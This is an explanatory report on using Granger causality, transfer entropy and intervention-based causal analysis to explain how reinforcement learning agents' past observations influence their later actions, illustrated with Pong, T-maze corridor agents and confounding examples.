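# Granger causality and temporal-spatial causal models for explaining how reinforcement learning agents act over time

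## What does it mean to explain an action by something the agent saw earlier?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The agent may drive a car, trade shares or play a video game. Most agents now compute their actions with a neural network, and inspecting the network's thousands or millions of numbers does not show why the agent acted as it did. An action is even harder to explain when its cause lies in the past. For example, an agent may turn left because of a sign it passed a hundred steps ago, when nothing now in view is related to the sign.

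One way to look for such links starts from Granger causality, the idea that a cause helps to predict its effect, which the economist Clive Granger developed for time series. In *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to agents that work from images. Their temporal-spatial causal interpretation (TSCI) model is a network that learns which parts of the recent frames an agent needs to keep acting as it does. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning needs its own treatment because a single observation is often too little to act well on, and because an observation affects later decisions as well as the current one. When a method of this kind links an old observation to a new action, we still need to ask whether the observation caused the action or the two merely occur together. Answering that requires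 some vocabulary and a clear account of how past observations can affect present actions.

### The agent and its world

In Pong, an Atari table-tennis game, the agent receives an observation at each step, here one video frame, and responds with an action, such as moving its paddle up. The game then returns a reward, a single number that is 0 on most steps, +1 when the agent wins a point and −1 when it loses one. The policy is the function that turns the agent's input into an action or, more often, into a probability for each action. For example, it might give 0.9 to "up" and 0.1 to "down" for a particular frame.

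Reward measures how things are going right now. The value function, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains the difference, measures how they will go in the long run. When the ball is flying towards a corner that the opponent cannot reach, the reward is still 0 but the value is already high. Formally, the value at step t is the expected sum

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where r stands for reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point that comes 100 steps later than another counts for about 37 percent as much.

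The history is the alternating sequence of the agent's observations and actions, up to and including the current observation. Shi and colleagues write it as o₀a₀o₁a₁…aₜ₋₁oₜ. After two steps of Pong, it consists of three frames and two paddle moves.

Very few policies receive the whole history, and a single frame often leaves out something the agent needs. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses Pong as an example. One frame shows where the ball is, but a second frame is needed to show where it is going. This is called partial observability, meaning that one observation does not contain everything needed to act well. The complete state of an Atari game is stored in 128 bytes of the console's memory, but the player sees only the screen.

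Frame stacking is the simple remedy. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an agent whose input is the last four frames, each cropped to an 84-by-84-pixel grey image. That is enough for many games. Hausknecht and Stone examined 49 Atari games and could not identify one that remained partially observable with four frames. But anything that appeared only in earlier frames is missing from the input.

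A recurrent state can carry information from further back. It is a set of numbers that the network updates at each step by combining them with the new observation, and the policy acts on the result. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of a standard game-playing network with a recurrent layer and gave the network a single frame per step. They then made Pong harder by blanking out each frame with probability one half. The agent still played well, although no single frame showed the ball's velocity, and individual units in the recurrent layer responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle.

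The right remedy for a game depends on how far back the relevant past lies. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) sort their test games this way in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. In their version of Breakout, the ball sometimes disappears from view, but the reward depends only on some fixed number of recent steps, so a long enough stack of frames is sufficient. In their Minesweeper, the relevant past grows with the length of the game, so no fixed stack is long enough. An agent can also use both remedies. The agents that Shi and colleagues set out to explain pass a stack of four frames through a recurrent layer, so a frame from two steps ago can influence the present action in more than one way.

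### Three routes from the past to a present action

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write down the whole loop between agent and world as four dependencies. With w for the state of the world, m for the agent's memory, o for the observation and a for the action, they come to this:

```
wₜ  depends on  wₜ₋₁ and aₜ₋₁
oₜ  depends on  wₜ
mₜ  depends on  mₜ₋₁ and oₜ
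aₜ  depends on  mₜ
```

Every line also involves chance. A reader can follow the dependencies forward to see how the first observation, o₀, could influence the action at step 10.

One path stays inside the agent. The observation changes the memory m₀, which changes m₁, and so on up to m₁₀ and the action. When m is a recurrent state, the intermediate changes need not be visible from outside. Frame stacking is a simple kind of memory that holds the last few frames and drops the oldest as each new one arrives, so the older frames it holds are part of the present input. In Pong, this is how the ball's position three frames ago affects the current paddle move.

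The other path runs through the environment. The observation o₀ changes the action a₀, which changes the world and therefore what the agent sees from then on. For example, a Pong agent moves its paddle up because of an early frame. Some steps later, the current frame shows the paddle near the top of the screen, and the agent's next move depends on that position. The early frame has influenced the later move even if the agent remembers nothing from one step to the next.

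It is easy to forget that what an agent saw earlier can affect its later actions through the world, without any internal memory, and this has surprised people who were trying to test memory. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a task in the shooting game Doom that was supposed to require memory. The agent constantly loses health in a room full of acid, and a column in the room carries information it needs. In preliminary runs, an agent without memory learned to keep the column in sight at all times, even after the researchers had filled the room with walls that blocked the view from many angles. *Learning Policies with External Memory* had earlier used the same possibility deliberately, by giving the agent some bits in its surroundings that it can set and later read. A policy without internal memory may then do well.

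Nobody has to provide such bits on purpose. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. The agents acted only on the current observation, which covered at most the nine cells around them. With the shortest path drawn on the floor, a simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. In another experiment, the path was the agent's own trail, which faded with time. A learner with 256 weights per action that could see its trail did at least as well as a larger learner that could not. "Memory" in these comparisons means the number of weights an agent needs to learn the task, not what it carries between steps, so the results don't measure how much of the past any single action reflects. But the agents in the trail experiment had no internal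 route from an early observation to a late action, so any influence of one on the other must have passed through the environment.

### A corridor with a cue

The standard test for memory in this field is the T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits it to Bakker (2001) and describes a version with a hallway of length 10. Only the first cell shows which side the reward is on, and at the junction the agent receives +4 for choosing the correct side and −0.1 for the wrong one. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) uses corridors of 5 to 80 identical cells and calculates that an agent must remember log₂R bits for R possible cues, or one bit when the cue is just "left" or "right".

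A slightly wider corridor, with left, middle and right lanes, shows the difference between the routes. At step 0 the agent sees a cue for left or right, with equal probability. It then walks to the junction, where at step 10 it must turn to the cued side to earn a reward of 1. Each observation shows the agent's lane and whether it has reached the junction, but only the observation at step 0 shows the cue. Three hypothetical agents solve this task perfectly.

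Agent M (for memory) has a recurrent state, in which it stores the cue as one bit. It walks down the middle lane regardless of the cue, then turns at the junction according to the bit. M's observations from step 1 to step 10 are therefore the same after either cue.

Agent W (for world) has no recurrent state and no stack of frames, so its policy uses only the current observation. When it sees the cue, it steps into the lane on the cue's side. From then on it stays in whatever lane it is in, and at the junction it turns to the side of that lane. By step 10, only W's position, and nothing inside W, reflects the cue.

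Agent R (for repeat) has the same build as M and also walks down the middle, but its corridor shows the cue twice, at steps 0 and 1. The two cues always match, and either alone would be enough to determine which way R should turn.

Déletang and colleagues trained two agents similar to M and W in a T-maze where a patch of grass or sand at the start shows which side the reward is on. The agents can see only one tile around their bodies. One agent has a recurrent layer. The other has none and instead "off-loads" the cue onto its position near one of the walls. These agents are harder to tell apart than M and W because the one with the recurrent layer also walks along the cue's side. Recordings of the two look much the same, and Déletang and colleagues argue that an analyst cannot know which kind of agent is in the maze without intervening, that is, setting something to a chosen value from outside.

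### Direct and total effect

If someone asks how much the cue influences the turn at step 10, there are two quantities they could have in mind. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines both. The total effect of X on Y is how Y responds when an experimenter sets X from outside and lets everything else follow as it will. For the corridor it is the difference

P(turn left, with the cue set to left) − P(turn left, with the cue set to right)

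and it covers every route from cue to turn, including the one through the world. The direct effect is how Y responds to a change in X while all the other factors in the analysis stay fixed.

The direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill's direct effect may therefore be harmful, but preventing pregnancies offsets some or all of that harm, depending on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant.

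What to keep fixed is partly a choice, and with agents the choice matters a good deal. Analysts usually fix the other observations. For example, an analyst can take a recorded walk down the corridor, change the cue at step 0, feed the network the recorded observations for steps 1 to 10 unchanged, and look at its output at the end. The recurrent state is not fixed here, because it is part of the agent's own computation, and the network recomputes it from the altered sequence. Under this convention, an influence that travels through the stack or the recurrent state is direct, and one that travels through the world is not. An analyst who also froze the recurrent state would correctly find no direct effect of an old cue in any agent without a stack, but that result would not be very useful.

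The direct effect of an earlier observation also depends on the values at which the other observations are held. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin is held at the untreated level, which is none, but it has one if aspirin is held at some positive dose. Pearl calls the first quantity the natural direct effect, because the other variables keep the values they would have had without the change, and the second the controlled direct effect, because the experimenter picks the values. Replaying the recorded observations gives the natural direct effect, while feeding the network observations chosen by the analyst gives the controlled one. The two can easily differ because neural networks are far from linear.

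### Three things "why did it do that?" can mean

Suppose the cue said left, agent W has just turned left at the junction, and someone asks why.

They may want to know which inputs the network used. At step 10, W's policy receives only the current observation, and the lane is the part of it that determines the turn. So the answer is "because it was in the left lane", with no mention of the cue.

They may instead want to know which event in the world made the difference. Then the answer is the cue, because under W's rule a cue for right would have sent it into the right-hand lane and round the other corner. Both answers are correct, but they refer to observations ten steps apart. For M, both answers lead to the cue, because the bit that M's policy reads at the junction is a record of it. A method that correctly answers the question about inputs can therefore mislead the analyst about the events,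 and whether it does depends on a fact about the agent that the analyst may not know.

Or they may be asking how the agent acquired the habit. In another experiment by Déletang and colleagues, an agent has to reach a reward behind a door that is sometimes open and sometimes closed, and a key lies in the room. One of their agents fetches the key every time, even when the door is already open. It does this because it trained only in rooms where the door was closed, so nothing it sees during the episode explains the unnecessary detour.

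Answering that last kind of question requires evidence about what the agent practised on in training, what earned it reward, and what it never encountered. Granger tests and the TSCI model analyse an agent that has already been trained, so the rest of this report deals with the other two kinds of question, which concern the inputs a network used and the events that made a difference.

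## What does a Granger test measure?

A Granger test measures how much the past of one series helps predict another. Economists often see two quantities, such as prices and wages, move together and cannot tell which drives the other or whether the influence runs both ways. *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) proposed a definition of causality that economists could check against data.

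Suppose we predict the next value of a series X as well as anyone could, using all the information in the universe up to now. Then we repeat the prediction after deleting the history of another series, Y. Granger writes σ²(X | U) for the variance of the prediction errors when Y's history is included, and σ²(X | U − Y) for the variance without it. Y causes X if

σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y)

that is, if losing Y makes the predictions worse. When the inequality also holds with X and Y swapped, Granger speaks of feedback. An agent and its world usually show feedback, because observations help to predict actions and actions help to predict the next observations.

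In 1980 Granger restated the definition in terms of probabilities, in an essay reprinted as *Testing for Causality* (2001). Y causes X if, for some set of values A,

P(Xₜ₊₁ ∈ A | Ωₜ) ≠ P(Xₜ₊₁ ∈ A | Ωₜ − Yₜ)

where Ωₜ is everything known at time t and Ωₜ − Yₜ is the same knowledge without Y's history. This version covers any change in how likely the values of X are, and not only a change in the size of the errors.

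One of the definition's two principles is that a cause comes before its effect. The test assumes this without checking it. The essay uses a thought experiment to explain why the assumption helps. It describes a universe that contains only two variables, X and Y, which are strongly correlated. If God told us that X does not cause Y, we might reasonably conclude that Y causes X. Time order gives us this kind of information, because the future cannot cause the past.

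The other principle is that a cause contains information about its effect that is available nowhere else. In agent R's corridor, the two cues always match, so neither cue meets this condition. If the analyst deletes one, the other still predicts the turn.

Granger's definitions assume access to all the information in the universe, which he called their "one completely unreal aspect". The 1969 paper replaces the universe with a set D of the series that the analyst considers relevant, so every result is relative to D. If D leaves out a series that drives both X and Y, the test may indicate a link between them that does not exist. *Directed Information* (2026) notes that later versions of the idea have the same limitation. Granger also used only linear predictions and judged them only by the variance of their errors. The full name for this restricted definition was "linear causality in mean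 with respect to a specified set D", which most users have since shortened to "Granger causality".

### The test, step by step

Let y be the series we want to predict and x the possible cause. The first step is to regress y on its own past, here with two lags:

yₜ = c + a₁yₜ₋₁ + a₂yₜ₋₂ + error

The second step is to add the past of x:

yₜ = c + a₁yₜ₋₁ + a₂yₜ₋₂ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + b₂xₜ₋₂ + error

If x's past doesn't help predict y, b₁ and b₂ are both zero. The test therefore compares the errors of the two regressions. It starts with y's own past because most series resemble their recent values, and x's past may only contain information that is already in y's past.

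Suppose we have 200 usable time steps. The sum of squared errors is 200 for the short regression and 160 for the long one. The long regression has five coefficients, including the constant, which leaves 200 − 5 = 195 degrees of freedom. The F-statistic divides the improvement per added coefficient by the remaining error per degree of freedom:

F = ((200 − 160) / 2) / (160 / 195) = 20 / 0.82 ≈ 24.4

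If x's past were irrelevant, F would exceed about 3.0 only one time in twenty, and it would reach 24.4 less than once in a billion times, so we would conclude that x Granger-causes y. These probabilities are right only if the regression describes the data reasonably well. Cekic, Grandjean and Renaud (2017), in *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience*, warn that users often don't check this. Among other things, the series should be stationary, meaning their averages and correlations do not change over time.

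F says how confident we can be that there is some improvement, but it's a poor measure of how large the improvement is. For size, analysts use the logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances:

ln(200 / 160) ≈ 0.22

With ten times as much data and the same proportional improvement, F would rise to about 249 while the log ratio stayed at 0.22. The distinction matters for agents because a simulated agent can easily produce a million steps of data. With that many steps and two added lags, cutting the squared error by 0.01% gives an F of about 50, which is highly statistically significant even though the improvement explains almost nothing about the agent.

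We also have to choose the number of lags. With too few, the regression cannot capture the effect. A test with two lags cannot link a cue at step 0 to a turn at step 10, however many walks down the corridor we record. With too many, the regression uses data to estimate useless coefficients. Cekic and colleagues mention two standard compromises, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which favour a good fit but penalise each coefficient. They advise using the same number of lags in both regressions when comparing the errors.

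Even with a well-chosen number of lags, a Granger test assumes that the delay between cause and effect stays the same. *Variable-lag Granger Causality for Time Series Analysis* (Amornbunchornvej, Zheleva and Berger-Wolf, 2019) gives the example of two people on a walk, where one sets the route and the other follows. The delay between them changes when the follower stops to tie a shoe and then catches up. The paper's method stretches and compresses the leader's series in time until it lines up with the follower's, then adds the aligned series to the regression. An agent that walks down a corridor at varying speeds poses the same problem, since the cue may come ten steps before the turn in one episode and fifteen in another.

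Adding coefficients to a regression never increases its squared error on the data used to fit it, and almost always reduces it. The F-test corrects for this, but only if its assumptions hold. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) argued that a test should rely mainly on forecasts of data not used to fit the regression. Using such forecasts, they could not reject the hypothesis that total advertising has no causal effect on total consumer spending, but they found some evidence that spending may cause advertising.

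### More than two series

A vector autoregression extends the regression to many series at once. It predicts every series from the past of all of them:

xₜ = A⁽¹⁾xₜ₋₁ + A⁽²⁾xₜ₋₂ + … + A⁽ᴷ⁾xₜ₋ₖ + error

Here xₜ is a list of p numbers, one for each series, and each A is a p-by-p table of coefficients. Series j does not Granger-cause series i if the entry in row i and column j is zero in all K tables. Because the regression includes every series, the test measures what j's past adds to the prediction of i beyond the pasts of all the other series, including i itself.

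When the analysis includes other series, a test of one-step predictions can miss an influence that passes through one of them. Suppose rain in the hills raises a river upstream one day later, and the upstream level determines the level in a town the day after that. Today's upstream level is then enough to predict tomorrow's level in the town, and today's rain adds nothing. But today's rain does help predict the town's level in two days, because it has not yet affected the upstream level. So rain is a Granger cause of the town's river level at a horizon of two days, but not at one. Renault and Dufour (1998), in *Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series*, work out the general theory and show that non-causality at one step can differ from non-causality at longer horizons only when the analysis includes series besides the cause and the effect.

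### From errors to information

Linear regression works poorly on categorical data. If we code a Pong agent's "up" as 1 and "down" as 0, a regression may predict 1.3, which corresponds to no action. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, called definitions based on linear prediction inadequate for discrete data and used conditional independence instead. Under this definition, x does not cause y if, once we know y's past, knowing x's past does not change the probabilities of y's next value.

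Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, turns this yes-or-no condition into an amount. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something we already know. With Y′ for the next value of Y, the transfer entropy from X to Y is

T(X → Y) = H(Y′ | Y) − H(Y′ | Y, X)

where H(Y′ | Y) is the uncertainty about Y′ that remains when we know Y's past, and H(Y′ | Y, X) is what remains when we know X's past as well.

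For example, if we don't know the cue, agent M is equally likely to turn left or right at the junction, so the uncertainty about its turn is 1 bit. Knowing the cue removes all of that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. If M followed the cue only 90 percent of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and the transfer entropy would be 0.53 bits.

For Gaussian variables related by linear equations, transfer entropy and Granger's measure are equivalent. A Gaussian error with variance σ² has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²), so the difference between two such entropies is half the log ratio of their variances. For the example with squared errors of 200 and 160, the difference is about 0.11 in natural units, or 0.16 bits.

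Transfer entropy doesn't assume the relationship is linear, but it needs much more data. With a few discrete values, we can estimate the probabilities by counting. For continuous values, Cekic and colleagues explain that the number of observations needed grows exponentially with the number of lags. This is why much applied work still uses regressions.

Reinforcement learning researchers also use Granger's idea to find where an agent's actions have the most effect on what follows. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang et al., 2025) starts from the transfer entropy between an action and the next state of the world. The paper shows that this can never exceed the uncertainty about the next state when the action is unknown, and calls this upper limit the causal capacity of the current state. To estimate it, the researchers let an agent act at random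 and count where it ends up. A crossroads with four equally likely exits has a capacity of 2 bits, while a passage with one possible next position has a capacity of zero. States with high capacity then become intermediate goals for training. In mazes and simulated houses, one learning algorithm trained this way had a success rate at least 25 percent higher on average than the methods it was compared with. But the agent's actual influence can be far below the upper limit. If wind blew the agent in a random direction whatever it did, the state would have a high capacity although the agent had no control there.

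### Neural networks as predictors

Neural networks can predict nonlinear series well, but it is hard to tell which inputs a trained network relies on. Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, designed networks that make this reliance visible. In the paper's model, the next value of series i is a function gᵢ of the past of all series, plus noise. Series j is not a Granger cause of i if gᵢ does not depend on the past of j.

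A separate network predicts each series, because a single network predicting all of them would mix their inputs in its hidden layers. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights that carry each input series into the network. The penalty groups the weights by input series and pushes a whole group to exactly zero unless including that series reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. After training, the input series with nonzero weights are the estimated Granger causes. One variant penalises longer lags more heavily, so that training also selects how many lags to use. Another replaces the fixed window of lags with a recurrent network, so the analyst does not have to set a maximum lag.

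Tank and colleagues tested the networks on simulated data from a model of climate dynamics, where they knew the true links. They scored how well each method ranked true links above false ones, with 100 for a perfect ranking and 50 for chance. With 1,000 time steps from a less chaotic version of the system, the network with a fixed window scored 99.1 and the recurrent one 90.0. On a more chaotic version, they scored 92.0 and 96.25. With 500 steps, all four scores were lower, and the recurrent network fell to 76.1 on the less chaotic system. These scores summarise results over many strengths of the penalty. Someone who analyses real data must choose one strength, which determines how many links appear.

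*Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists later extensions of the approach that find whether an effect is positive or negative, handle irregularly timed data, or predict all series with one network. The paper's own method compares several environments, some altered by an intervention, to separate real links from those that hidden confounders produce.

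Most neural methods still predict only the average of the next value. *Mask2Cause* (2026) shows that such methods miss a link when the past of x changes how widely y varies but not its average, while a measure based on the full probability distribution detects it. An agent's behaviour could easily change in this way. For example, a driving agent might pass a fog warning and then weave slightly to both sides of its lane. Its average steering angle would be the same as without the warning, so a test on averages would find no effect.

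### What changes when the series come from an agent

To run a Granger test on an agent, we record its observations and actions and check whether a past observation improves the prediction of an action. Since the actions are often discrete, the natural predictor is a classifier that gives each action a probability. We can train one classifier with the observation and one without it, then compare their log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the action the agent took. If both classifiers are good and we test them on fresh episodes, the difference in average log loss estimates the information that the observation adds.

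In most setups, the agent receives oₜ and then chooses aₜ within the same step, so oₜ belongs with the past even though they share the index t. Granger noticed a related problem in economic data. If x affects y after one month but we record both every two months, they seem to change at the same time.

Images make the test much harder. One 84-by-84 frame has 7,056 pixels, and a vector autoregression that treats each pixel as a series needs about 50 million coefficients for a single lag. Almost no pixel holds unique information either, because neighbouring pixels are nearly redundant. If we delete one pixel of the paddle in Pong, for example, the pixels around it still show where the paddle is.

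A pixel also covers only one fixed place on the screen, so its series stays dark for most of the game and lights up briefly when the ball crosses it. The ball's position predicts the paddle's movement, but no single pixel records that position. We could first convert the frames into series for the ball and the paddles, but then we would have to decide in advance which objects matter. The TSCI model of Shi and colleagues instead learns which regions of the recent frames to keep.

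Episodes raise another difficulty because an ordinary Granger test treats every time step as another example of the same relationship, but the cue in the corridor appears only once per walk. To test whether it predicts the turn at step 10, we need many walks, each of which contributes one example. The definition allows this, since it can apply to a single time step as well as a whole series. The walks must also differ. If neither the game nor the policy involves chance and every episode starts the same way, the agent repeats the same actions each time. The step number then predicts every action perfectly, and no observation can improve the prediction. Granger excluded such series in 1969, because no other series can help predict a series that is exactly predictable from its own past.

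An analyst can usually rerun an agent's policy, the function that produces its actions, whereas an economist can only estimate the function that produces next month's prices. To test whether an old frame affects the policy's output, the analyst can replace that frame in the recorded history, feed the history to the policy, and see whether the action probabilities change. This removal test can give a different result from a Granger test on the same recordings. Suppose a driving agent met only green lights while we were recording it. The colour of the light never varied, so it cannot improve any prediction, and a Granger test won't detect any influence. If we replace the green light with a red one and rerun the policy, the agent may brake. It may also behave strangely if it never met a red light in training either.

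## When does a Granger result show a cause of an agent's action?

A Granger cause helps to predict its effect, but changing it may not change the effect, as changing a cause in the usual sense would. Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, therefore call a series that passes Granger's test only "potentially" causal. They count it as an actual cause if an intervention on it at one moment changes something later.

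Under their definition, nature may determine a variable at time t as usual, or an experimenter may intervene by forcing it to a fixed value, setting it by a rule that depends on the past, or drawing it at random from a chosen distribution. The intervention must also be isolated. Whether it takes place must not depend on anything earlier or simultaneous, so an experimenter can't set the corridor's cue to "left" only when the floor is slippery. It may also affect the future only through the value it sets, which rules out changing the sign by hand if doing so blocks the agent's view.

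Recorded data can sometimes reveal what an intervention would do. Eichler and Didelez prove that this works if, once we know the recorded history up to time t, later values do not depend on whether the variable took its value naturally or an experimenter set it. For linear Gaussian series with mean zero, the result is especially simple. Setting series a to the value x* at time t changes the expected value of series b after h steps to

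φₕ · x*

where φₕ is the coefficient of a's latest value in the best prediction of b, h steps ahead, from everything known at time t.

In the river example, suppose a centimetre of rain in the hills raises the upstream level by 5 cm one day later, and each of those centimetres raises the level in the town by 0.6 cm the day after that. Then φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 5 × 0.6 = 3. An engineer who produced an extra centimetre of rain by seeding clouds would raise the river in the town by 3 cm two days later.

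This is a total effect, because the known history stops at time t and everything afterwards can change in response. Most Granger tests use the history up to the step before the predicted one, including whatever happens between cause and effect, so they are suited to finding direct effects. *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011) connects Granger's concept to Pearl's causal models through direct causality.

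### Conditions for a causal reading

The most important condition is that no hidden confounder links the candidate cause to the effect. *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems* (White and Lu, 2010) states a version of this condition called conditional exogeneity. Roughly, given the recorded history, the candidate cause must carry no information about the unrecorded influences on the effect. If this holds, one series Granger-causes another exactly when it is a structural cause, meaning it appears in the equation that produces the other series. White and Lu also prove that, when there is no structural cause, conditional exogeneity is equivalent to the absence of Granger causality. So if a Granger link is real and not a statistical fluke, either there is a structural cause or the condition fails, and we can't tell which from the link alone.

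A hidden confounder can make a Granger result misleading. *Time Series*, a chapter of the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference*, explains that the price of milk strongly influences the prices of both butter and cheese, but cheese takes much longer to make, so its price responds later. If we record only the prices of butter and cheese, a Granger test finds a one-way link from butter to cheese, because the past price of butter helps to predict the price of cheese and not the other way round. Raising the price of butter would not make cheese more expensive, even though the correct time order makes the result more convincing.

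Time order can also be unclear or wrong in the data. If two series influence each other faster than we record them, the present value of one may predict the present value of the other, but we cannot tell which is the cause. With agents we usually know the order, because the agent receives its observation before it acts. However, reinforcement learning software often stores an action with both the frame before it and the frame after it. If an analyst uses the later frame by accident, the paddle has already moved, and its new position predicts the move almost perfectly.

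The recording must also be frequent enough. Suppose X₁ influences X₂ after one step, but we record only every second step, so the influence always reaches X₂ at an unrecorded step. As the textbook chapter points out, changing a recorded value of X₁ then has no effect on any recorded value of X₂, and whether X₁ counts as a cause of X₂ depends on whether we allow interventions at unrecorded steps. An analyst can avoid this problem by logging every decision the agent makes, but it returns if the log is thinned to every tenth step to save storage.

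Finally, no variable may be an exact function of the others. If two series copy each other, so that Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ and Xₜ = Yₜ₋₁, then Y repeats its own value from two steps earlier. X's past adds nothing to the prediction, although changing X once would change Y at every second step from then on. Adding a little noise to the copying gives a positive Granger result, but the gain in prediction is tiny and shrinks to zero as the noise does. The chapter concludes that transfer entropy is a poor measure of how strong an influence is.

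Negative results depend on more of these conditions than positive results do. For two series without a hidden confounder, the chapter proves that a Granger link from X to Y always means that X influences Y. To conclude from a missing link that X has no influence, we must also assume that nothing acts instantaneously and that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Exact copying violates the last assumption. It is common in video games, many of which always shift a character by the same number of pixels for the same joystick movement, although the textbook calls it a rather artificial case.

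### The corridor agents under test

The three corridor agents show what happens when these conditions fail. Each test in the table below uses a log of many walks. The Granger gain is how much uncertainty about the turn at step 10 falls when we add one observation to everything else in the log. For comparison, an analyst can alter only that observation in a recording and feed the recording to the policy. The last column shows the result of altering the corridor itself and letting the agent walk through it again.

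| Agent and observation | Granger gain | Altered recording | New walk in an altered corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, cue | 1 bit | turn flips | turn flips |
| W, cue | 0 bits | no change | turn flips |
| R, one of the two cues | 0 bits | depends on the network | depends on the network |
| R, both cues together | 1 bit | turn flips | turn flips |
| M, lamp, with a log that starts at step 1 | 0.53 bits | no change | no change |

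For M, which remembers the cue, the Granger test and both interventions lead to the same conclusion. The game chooses the cue at random, so there is no hidden confounder. In a corridor without the lamp, the log contains no other information about the cue, so the Granger test attributes the full 1 bit to it.

W stores the cue in its choice of lane, so the lane already reveals the cue and the gain is zero. This correctly shows that the cue has no direct effect on the turn, since W's policy at the junction uses only the lane. But it would mislead an analyst who wants to know whether the cue made any difference. That analyst can instead end the known history at step 0 and predict the turn from there. Before W has moved, only the cue gives any information about the turn, so the gain is 1 bit, matching the result of the new walk.

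Neither of R's two matching cues helps predict its turn once the other is known, even though R could not find the reward without them. We cannot tell what R would do if the cues disagreed. One network might follow the first cue and another the second, while a third might turn left unless both cues point right. All three behave identically in the normal corridor, so no amount of data recorded there can distinguish them. To tell them apart, an analyst has to show the agent conflicting cues.

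If the second cue were occasionally wrong, R's log would be informative, but the size of the gain would still be misleading. Suppose R always follows the first cue and the second is wrong in 1 percent of walks. Adding the first cue to the second then provides only 0.08 bits of information about R's action. The gain rises to 0.47 bits if the second cue is wrong in 10 percent of walks, and to 1 bit if it is random. R's dependence on the first cue is the same in every case, and the gain grows only because the second cue becomes a worse substitute for the first.

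The lamp can produce a false positive in a Granger test. Suppose we hang it halfway down M's corridor, where it lights up on the same side as the cue in 90 percent of walks. M ignores it. If the log starts at step 1, it leaves out the cue, which is then a hidden confounder because it influences both the lamp and the turn. The lamp then predicts the turn correctly in 90 percent of walks, a gain of 0.53 bits. More data makes the false positive look more certain. After 100 walks, a standard likelihood-ratio test would give a value of about 74, far above the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. If we add step 0 to the log, the lamp's gain drops to zero.

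An analyst could easily make this mistake with a real agent, because training software often stores experience in short segments, and the observation that mattered may come before the segment starts.

### Looking for hidden confounders in the data

Several methods try to make Granger results more reliable without new experiments. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles* (Adedayo, 2025) combines two tests and reports a link only if both are positive. The first checks whether two series are related when we ignore everything else. The second checks whether they are still related once we account for the histories of the other series.

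The second test removes links that arise because one series influences another through a third, or because a recorded third series influences both. But accounting for other variables can also create a false link. Suppose fires and burglars are unrelated, but both can set off the same alarm. If we know the alarm went off and there was no burglar, a fire becomes more likely. Statisticians call the alarm a collider. The first test protects against this mistake because fires and burglars are unrelated when we ignore the alarm.

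Adedayo tested the method on simulated data with 30 series and 5,000 time steps. When every influence took one step, the method found all the real links, and 94 percent of the links it reported were real. On another simulated dataset, made for a competing method, only 61 percent of the reported links were real.

In the corridor, the combined test would still report the lamp as a cause, because the lamp and the turn are related and remain so given everything in a log that lacks the cue. Adedayo's method assumes that there are no hidden variables, so it can't prevent this error. Requiring both tests to be positive can also remove a genuine cause. For example, an agent might see two independent pictures and turn left if they match and right if they don't. Neither picture alone helps predict the turn, so the first test is negative. But changing either picture would flip the turn, and once we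 know one picture, the other adds a full bit of information about the turn. This case violates another of the method's assumptions, faithfulness, which requires every causal link to produce a statistical dependence that no other influence cancels. The exception matters in practice because tasks that test memory often require agents to compare two things.

Granger's test compares the variance of the prediction errors, or residuals. *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2012) instead requires the residuals of the different series to be independent. If they are related, the model may be missing a variable, such as the price of milk. The textbook chapter reports some simulation evidence that series fitting such a restricted model are less likely to have a hidden confounder. Related residuals are a useful warning sign, but this check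 would not expose the lamp in a log of M's walks that starts at step 1. The log shows the lamp and then the turn, so a simple model in which M follows the lamp with 10 percent random errors fits it perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues use interventions that others have already made. Suppose an unrecorded change in consumer mood affects the sales of two products in every region, so that one product's sales appear to influence the other's. Comparing regions does not help, because this false link is equally strong everywhere. But if one region runs a promotion that changes how strongly one product's sales affect another's, a real link between them will have a different strength there. The method looks for such differences and does not require a record of which regions had a promotion or which links it affected.

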